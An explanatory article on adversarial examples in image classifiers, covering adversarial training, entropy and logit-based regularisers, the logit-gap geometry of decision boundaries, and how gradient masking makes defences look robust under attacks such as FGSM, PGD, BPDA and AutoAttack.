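# Entropy-based and loss-surface regularisers as defences against adversarial examples

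## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the appeal of a cheaper penalty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. Shifting each pixel value by roughly the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record made GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, label the panda a gibbon, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Most research uses image classifiers and a few standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

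The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and trains the model to classify them correctly. It has held up better than almost anything else researchers have tried, but it is slow. A faster alternative is to skip the attacks and add a regulariser to the training loss, a term that penalises some property of the model besides its errors. Several such penalties have performed well in their designers' own tests, but it is hard to tell whether they make adversarial examples rarer or only harder for one particular attack to find.

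### Logits, probabilities and entropy

For each input, a classifier with $C$ classes produces $C$ scores, called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest logit, which also gets the largest probability. During training, the usual measure of how bad an output is is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the true class $y$. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards 0.

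Prediction entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. It is low when the classifier is confident and high when it is unsure. The formula does not use the true label.

Lower entropy makes a classifier more confident, whether or not it is right. For example, if the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The entropy is 0.83 (in natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of 1.10 when all three probabilities are equal. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. This lowers the entropy to 0.44 and the loss to 0.14, but the prediction stays the same. If the second class were correct, the same doubling would lower the entropy by the same amount but raise the loss from 1.41 to 2.14.

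### What the attacker may do

Any claim of robustness depends on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

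Capability usually means a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. The attacker may replace the input $x$ with $x + \delta$ as long as the size of $\delta$, in a stated norm, is at most $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. Pixel values are stored on a scale from 0 to 255, so the common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defences, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. MNIST papers often allow a much larger budget, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the digits remain recognisable because they are close to pure black and white.

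The perturbation budget is supposed to be too small to change an image's correct label, and this mostly holds. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a small study with human volunteers to estimate that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label, so 100% accuracy on attacked images is not a sensible target. Real attackers also don't have to stay within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend the bounded setting, arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under looser rules too.

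A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret, and because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones but not the reverse.

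Accuracy under attack can depend heavily on which network supplies the gradients. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the same seven-step attack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using gradients from different networks. The attacked network was 50.0% accurate on examples built with its own gradients, 64.2% on examples built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on examples built on a copy trained only on clean images, close to the 87.3% it scored with no attack.

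### FGSM and PGD

The two standard white-box attacks both use the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. An attacker holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and follows this gradient to raise the loss, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

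$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each pixel's gradient and discards its size, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the worst perturbation the budget allows. Each change is negligible, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the effects add up. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

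Real loss functions bend, so a direction that raises the loss at $x$ may be the wrong one halfway to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. PGD-20 means twenty such steps. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Since one run may stall at a local maximum of the loss, a careful attacker restarts it from several such points and keeps any success.

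With too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, PGD finds much weaker adversarial examples than it could. Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255, so the attack could get from the centre of the allowed region to its edge in four steps and had three left to change direction. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it may not apply to networks trained with a penalty that deliberately reshapes the loss surface.

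### Adversarial training and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network to resist it. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples, and moves to the next batch. New examples are needed each time because every update changes the network they must fool. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD only approximates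 the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

An earlier method from Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes less computation, gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. It cut the MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But training on FGSM alone gave little protection against PGD at larger perturbation budgets, because a network can learn to resist only the narrow set of examples that a single step produces. PGD training therefore uses many steps, which is why it takes more computation.

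Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with $K$ steps therefore takes roughly $K + 1$ times as much computation as normal training. Their CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with seven PGD steps, about seven times as long. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the now common ten-step recipe takes nine times as much computation per iteration. Larger models and datasets multiply the total. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model needed 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks at 8/255, on a dataset where clean accuracy is close to 100%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged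 Sword* (2026) still lists the model first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimated that strong adversarial training takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as standard training, and proposed using penalties instead of adversarial examples. The case for penalties has since weakened because adversarial training now needs less compute. The "free" method reuses the gradients from each weight update to build the attack. It trained a model in 785 minutes that reached 46.8% accuracy against PGD-20, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step model. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM, added a random start and standard techniques for faster training, and reached 45% accuracy against PGD after six minutes of training.

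One-step training can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy against FGSM rises. Researchers are still working on ways to prevent this, including Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) in *SORA*. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) instead attacks only selected training images, which cuts the adversarial computation by up to a factor of three. A penalty now has to compete with these methods as well as with full PGD training.

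### Why adversarial accuracy is an upper bound

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, researchers would measure the share for which *no* permitted perturbation causes an error, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run attacks instead. A successful attack on an image proves that the model is vulnerable there, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, as *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) explains. The measured figure can therefore only overstate the true one. Certified methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists near a given input, often understate robustness badly.

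The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how far the number can move while the network stays the same:

| White-box attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

When Shafahi and colleagues later ran 100 steps on the publicly released network, its accuracy fell only to 45.3%. This plateau is a good sign because it means the attack has converged. A better attack could still exist, though, because a longer run of the same method may keep getting stuck in the same places.

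Testing a defence with different attacks helps more than repeating the same one. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark today, runs four attacks, one of them black-box, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Suppose two attacks each break 30 images in 100, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but only 40% against an attacker who can use both. Even a varied set of standard attacks may miss a weakness specific to a new defence, so Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for that defence. Their main worry is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

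### Two families of penalty

A penalty defence trains on clean inputs, sometimes with random noise added, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda R(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

where $R$ is the regulariser and $\lambda$ sets its strength. One family acts on the classifier's outputs, in the hope that changing its confidence or the size of its logits will make the predicted label harder to flip. These penalties cost almost nothing, because training computes the logits anyway. The other family acts on the loss surface, meaning the loss as a function of the input with the weights held fixed, and its designers hope that a flatter or straighter surface around each training input will leave a small perturbation with little effect. These penalties usually need some extra gradient computation. They have a natural model to copy, since PGD training itself flattens and smooths the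 loss surface.

Some output penalties encourage confident predictions and others discourage them. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, set $R$ equal to the prediction entropy, which penalises the classifier for being unsure. They argued that networks leave too many inputs with the top two classes almost tied, so a slight perturbation can swap them. Label smoothing, by contrast, trains the classifier towards targets that stop short of certainty, and logit squeezing penalises large logits directly. In the three-class example, moving from logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 lowers the entropy penalty but raises the logit-squeezing penalty.

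Cubuk and colleagues knew that their penalty was the reverse of earlier ones, which others had introduced to improve accuracy on clean data. They reported that raising confidence improved resistance to white-box attacks. In the label-smoothing paper, Shafahi and colleagues reported that lowering confidence also improved it, provided that they added random noise to the training images. Either confidence does not determine how hard an input is to attack, or at least one of these gains is an artefact of the attacks used to measure it.

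## What decides how far an input must move before the label changes

A classifier changes its answer when the logit of another class overtakes the logit of the true class. The size of the perturbation needed depends on the gap between the two logits at the original input and on how fast an attacker can shrink that gap by moving the input. Dividing the gap by this rate gives a rough distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the top two logits are equal. Most penalty defences try to change either the gap or the rate, but changing one tends to change the other.

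### The logit gap divided by the gradient difference

Take a correctly classified input $x$ with true class $y$ and a rival class $k$. The logit gap is $\Delta_k = z_y - z_k$, which is positive. For a small perturbation $\delta$, each logit changes by roughly $\delta^\top \nabla_x z$, so the new gap is

$$\Delta_k(x+\delta) \approx \Delta_k(x) + \delta^\top g_k, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k$$

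The attacker wants the second term to be as negative as possible. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its entry in $g_k$. This lowers the gap by $\epsilon \|g_k\|_1$, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values. The gap reaches zero at

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

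and the estimated distance is the smallest $\epsilon_k$ over all rivals. This is the version that Shafahi and colleagues derive in the label-smoothing paper. The nearest rival is usually the class with the second-highest logit, but a class further behind can be nearer if its gap closes faster. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, the $\ell_2$ norm of $g_k$ replaces the $\ell_1$ norm. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this pairing of norms also produces the FGSM direction.

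Cubuk and colleagues had earlier derived a version for an attacker who moves a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the loss. They number the classes from the highest logit down and put the threshold for class $j$ at

$$\hat\epsilon_j = \frac{\Delta_{1j}}{\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1}$$

where $\Delta_{1j}$ is the gap between the first and $j$-th logits, and $\Gamma_i$ is the rate at which logit $i$ rises as the input moves in that direction. With two classes, the denominator is simply $\|g\|_2$. With more, the loss gradient mixes in the other classes, so the attack may approach the nearest boundary at an angle and need a slightly longer step. The formula therefore describes one particular attack, whereas the first one describes the best perturbation available if the logits were linear.

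Cubuk and colleagues simplified further by replacing each $\Gamma_i$ with its average over the dataset and keeping only the second-ranked class. They had some grounds for ignoring the other classes, since the second-ranked class was the first to overtake in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50/255. Only the gap then differs between inputs, so widening small gaps looks like the obvious defence, which led them to their entropy penalty. But the averages are specific to one trained network. A penalty that widens the gaps produces a different network with different averages, which the simplified formula can't predict.

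### Three ways to raise the ratio

Training can raise the ratio by widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients of the logits, or aligning those gradients with each other. Alignment is the least obvious of these. If the gradients of two logits each have an $\ell_1$ norm of 20 and point in opposite directions, the norm of their difference is 40. If the gradients are identical, the difference is zero, and to first order no perturbation can change the gap between the logits, however steep both are.

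*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a large-margin loss that trains on the ratio itself, pushing the estimated distance of each training input above a chosen minimum. The loss contains input gradients, so an exact weight update needs second derivatives, which take too much computation in practice.

Shafahi and colleagues found that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training shrank the logit gaps but shrank the gradient differences far more, so the ratio of gap to gradient difference rose. The gradients also became slightly better aligned. The researchers suggest that the gaps shrink because a network under attack during training makes more mistakes, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so less confident outputs give a lower loss.

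Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that adversarial training shrinks the gaps between logits. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 94.5% accurate on clean images and 0.00% accurate under two of AutoAttack's attacks, while their adversarially trained network scored 74.0% and 41.5%. The robust network had much smaller gaps, many of them near zero and few above five. Within that network, however, images with large gaps were the most likely to be classified correctly under attack. Seguin and colleagues also found that the largest logits on training images grew late in adversarial training while the network stayed robust, which counts against the idea that small logits make a network robust.

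The link between gap and distance within a single network is fairly general. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated distances for 32 robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, using an attack that searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. They ranked the test images by distance and by logit gap, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Thirty models scored between 0.68 and 0.85. The other two, which scored 0.28 and 0.43, came from methods that try to enlarge the input-space distance directly. One of these two was 63.89% accurate under attack, better than most of the thirty. So the gap often shows which inputs need the smallest change before a given robust model changes their label, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is more robust.

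### Rescaling the logits

The gap can be misleading when the network changes, because it can grow without changing the estimated distance. For example, if a two-class network has a gap of 2 and the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient difference is 40, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated distance is $2/40 = 0.05$, or about 13/255. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the gap and the gradient difference by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays at 0.05.

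| Logits multiplied by | Gap | Gradient difference | Estimated distance | Entropy (nats) | $\ell_1$ norm of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.688 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.365 | 4.77 |
| 10 | 20 | 400 | 0.05 | about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Entropy falls from nearly its two-class maximum of 0.693 nats to nearly zero, while the distance stays the same. This invariance also holds without the linear approximation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that multiplying the logits by any positive constant leaves every decision, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. Entropy alone therefore can't determine robustness. Penalising it helps only if training responds by changing the gap relative to the gradients, and the easiest response may be to rescale the logits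 instead.

The last column matters for penalties on the loss surface. With two classes, the norm of the cross-entropy gradient is $(1 - p_y)\|g\|_1$. Scaling up drives $1 - p_y$ towards zero much faster than it enlarges $g$, while scaling down shrinks $g$ and $1 - p_y$ cannot exceed one half. The norm peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and falls on either side, so a network can flatten its loss by becoming more or less confident without moving the decision boundary.

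In exact arithmetic, none of this should hinder FGSM or PGD, because with two classes rescaling leaves the sign of every pixel's gradient unchanged. (With more classes, it also changes how heavily the loss gradient weights each rival, so the direction can turn somewhat.) Finite precision causes the problem. In the example with a gap of 20, the true class has a probability of about $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The true class then drops out of the computed gradient, and the attack follows the rival's gradient alone. Once the gap passes about 100, the rival's probability also underflows to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

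*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a defended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy under PGD was still 78.94%, whatever the step size, because almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and the full AutoAttack ensemble cut accuracy to 40.22%.

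An older example is defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, with the logits divided by a temperature $T$ during training but not afterwards. The network therefore learns larger logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the average $\ell_1$ norm of the logits on MNIST at 5.8 without distillation and 482 with $T = 100$. An existing attack that changes as few pixels as possible succeeded 0.45% of the time against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner switched to the gradient of the output probabilities, divided the logits by $T$ to stop that gradient vanishing, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack produced its chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% of images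 and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had added no security.

A more systematic remedy is to divide the logits by the current gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant, before computing the loss. All three rows of the table then give the attacker the same gradient. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how rounding and underflow errors depend on this gap. They chose the scaling factor that minimises the worst-case error, whereas earlier work had fixed it at 1.

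### Where the linear estimate fails

For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, apart from the effect of pixel limits. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, give the two-class case, in which a per-pixel budget of $\epsilon$ lowers the score of the correct class by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the weight vector. The true distance may be longer than this formula gives because a pixel that is already black can't get darker.

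A neural network's gradients change as the input moves. In the earlier example, the gap was 2 and the gradient difference was 40. If the rate at which the gap closes rises steadily from 40 to 80 over the first 0.05 of the path, the gap reaches zero at about 0.037. If the rate instead falls steadily to zero over the same stretch, only half the gap has closed by 0.05. The gradient at the starting point is the same in both cases, so a second-order bound includes curvature to try to distinguish them.

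Shafahi and colleagues tested the estimate by counting the test images whose predicted distance exceeded the budget and comparing the count with accuracy under FGSM. They ran FGSM once on the cross-entropy loss and once on the difference between logits.

| Network and budget | Predicted accuracy | FGSM on cross-entropy | FGSM on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
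| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |

The formula's prediction closely matches the FGSM result on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but FGSM is a lenient test because it relies on the same straight-line assumption as the formula. PGD-20 cuts the same network's accuracy to about 46%, so the formula overstates its robustness by nine points. For the ordinary networks, the formula's prediction of zero is probably more accurate than the FGSM result, since FGSM's single full-sized step can overshoot nearby inputs that the network misclassifies.

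On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the formula is badly wrong in the opposite direction. Shafahi and colleagues call it a good ballpark figure there. That description is too favourable, because the network kept 93.20% accuracy even under a 40-step PGD attack. The perturbation allowed on MNIST is almost ten times that on CIFAR-10, so the linear approximation has to hold over a much longer distance. When Cubuk and colleagues compared predicted and actual thresholds for every MNIST test image, they also found close agreement only where the threshold was small.

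Many networks are piecewise linear, so the formula is exact if the linear piece around the input reaches the boundary. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, note that it usually doesn't. But when they compared the Euclidean version with actual attacks, it gave fairly realistic distances for their ImageNet networks. They trained those networks with a penalty on the input gradient, so the agreement may not carry over to other kinds of training.

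Turning the estimate into a guarantee requires the steepest gradient difference anywhere nearby, instead of the one at $x$. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved that no perturbation smaller than

$$\min\left\{\min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\max_{x' \in B(x,R)} \|\nabla z_y(x') - \nabla z_k(x')\|_1},\; R\right\}$$

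can change the label, where $B(x,R)$ contains every input within $R$ of $x$ in the per-pixel norm. The gap can't close faster than the steepest slope in the ball allows, and the cap at $R$ is there because the maximum covers nothing outside it. A coarser version, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still uses, divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko found that their local slopes were up to eight times smaller than the global limits, which makes the guaranteed distance correspondingly larger. But they could compute bounds on those slopes only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer.

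For deep networks, researchers often settle for estimating the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient at $x$. This estimate can mislead when the defence penalises gradients at the training inputs, because training can flatten the surface at those points and leave it steep a short distance away. The estimated distance then increases even if the boundary has not moved.

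## How a defence can appear robust when it is not

An attack can fail because it misses adversarial examples that exist. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack reaches. Nobody can compute it exactly, but every stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% in theirs, so at least 65 points of its apparent robustness were obscurity.

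Gradient masking makes a network obscure to attacks that rely on gradients, such as FGSM and PGD, and it can arise in several ways.

### How a gradient becomes useless

When a model's outputs are very confident, rounding can reduce the gradient to zero, so a penalty that enlarges the logits can stop PGD without moving the decision boundary. Careless code can have a similar effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(\cdot))$. This step changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and attacks succeeded once it was removed.

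A bumpy loss surface causes a different problem, because the gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. The defence k-Winners-Take-All creates such a surface deliberately. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change to the input alters which values are kept and makes the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the logit gap along a random direction, changing the input by no more than 0.1%, and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient on one stretch gives no information about the next.

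k-Winners-Take-All, combined with adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps in the loss by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and 100 such steps cut the accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better. The combination probably did worse because masking also weakened the attack that supplied the training examples, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

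A gradient can also be smooth and well above zero but point in an unhelpful direction. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, produced this effect with label smoothing in a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with large random starts. The network's accuracy under PGD-20 was 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with heavy label smoothing, although it was not really robust. They argue that smoothing flattens the loss only close to the training images, so the gradient there does not show where the network is still vulnerable. The effect was much smaller when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

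A defence can also appear robust because of a problem with the attacker's loss. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the attack in the wrong direction. An attack designed to correct this beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

The best-known study of masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

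Most of the seven defences either passed the image through a hard-to-differentiate step before the classifier or added randomness during classification. When a component had no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran it normally in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When a defence ran a long optimisation loop on the image, they changed variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

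Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' white-box attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. There was already a sign of weakness in the original evaluation, where adversarial examples made on another model cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker with less information had therefore done better than one with full access.

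Athalye and colleagues list this and four other warning signs:

- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- One-step attacks beat iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images. They should always succeed, since the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else.
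- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

The two defences that did not mask their gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it. The variant kept only 15% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget, but its designers had tested it properly and claimed little more than that.

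Unlike most of the seven, penalty defences usually leave an ordinary, differentiable network with no randomness, so BPDA and averaging over random draws are of little use against them. Any masking is in the trained weights, so reading the code will not reveal it, and it may not trigger the warning signs either. Naseer and colleagues found that recent defences combining label smoothing with one-step attacks during training generally passed checks for these signs but lost much of their accuracy under a better attack.

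### Tests that expose masking

The simplest test is to run PGD for longer and from more starting points. The k-Winners-Take-All evaluation used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts alone often lower accuracy by ten points or more. Longer attacks with many restarts also undid most of the gains first reported for logit pairing, another penalty defence.

Larger attack steps can help because small ones may never leave a flat or bumpy patch around the image. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, compares fixed step sizes with an automatic rule on 43 models. The automatic rule usually worked better. Where a fixed step worked better, the best size was mostly twice the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the allowed region in one step, and the defences masked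 their gradients.

Another test is to replace the attack's cross-entropy loss with a loss on the logits, such as $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$. This is the negative of the logit gap, so it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. It contains no exponentials, so the gradient does not vanish just because the classifier is confident. In the same comparison, this switch lowered average accuracy under the strongest standard version of PGD from 54.84% to 50.42%.

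Gradient-free attacks query the network's outputs instead of differentiating through it. Uesato and colleagues adapted a method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, evaluates the logit gap $f$ a short distance $h$ either way along it, and estimates the gradient as

$$g = \frac{f(x + hv) - f(x - hv)}{2h}\,v$$

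The attack averages this over many random vectors, takes a step that shrinks the gap, and projects the result back inside the budget. Because $h$ is a finite distance, the estimate can detect a slope that an exact derivative misses.

If a network's gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples, SPSA should do slightly worse than PGD, since SPSA has less information. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports this comparison for a network trained with extra unlabelled images. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most images.

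SPSA still estimates a gradient, so masking can affect it too. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients by using random search. Its $\ell_\infty$ version starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, with each value raised or lowered by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets the perturbation inside it to plus or minus the budget in each colour channel, and keeps the change only if the logit gap shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

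Transfer from other models is the weakest of these tests. It can expose masking when it succeeds, as it did with thermometer encoding, but its failure is little evidence that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or lower. Two networks with the same architecture may have different weaknesses if their training started from different random weights. Naseer and colleagues instead use an unmasked model to guide the direction of an attack that follows the defended network's own gradients.

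### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several of these tests and needs no tuning. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, starting at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, Auto-PGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. One Auto-PGD attack uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is Square with 5,000 queries.

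With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$, the basic DLR loss is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the negative of the logit gap, so raising the loss pushes the network towards a mistake. If a defence multiplies every logit by a positive number $\alpha$, the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by $\alpha$, which cancels. The scaling therefore leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged at every input, even if $\alpha$ varies from one input to another.

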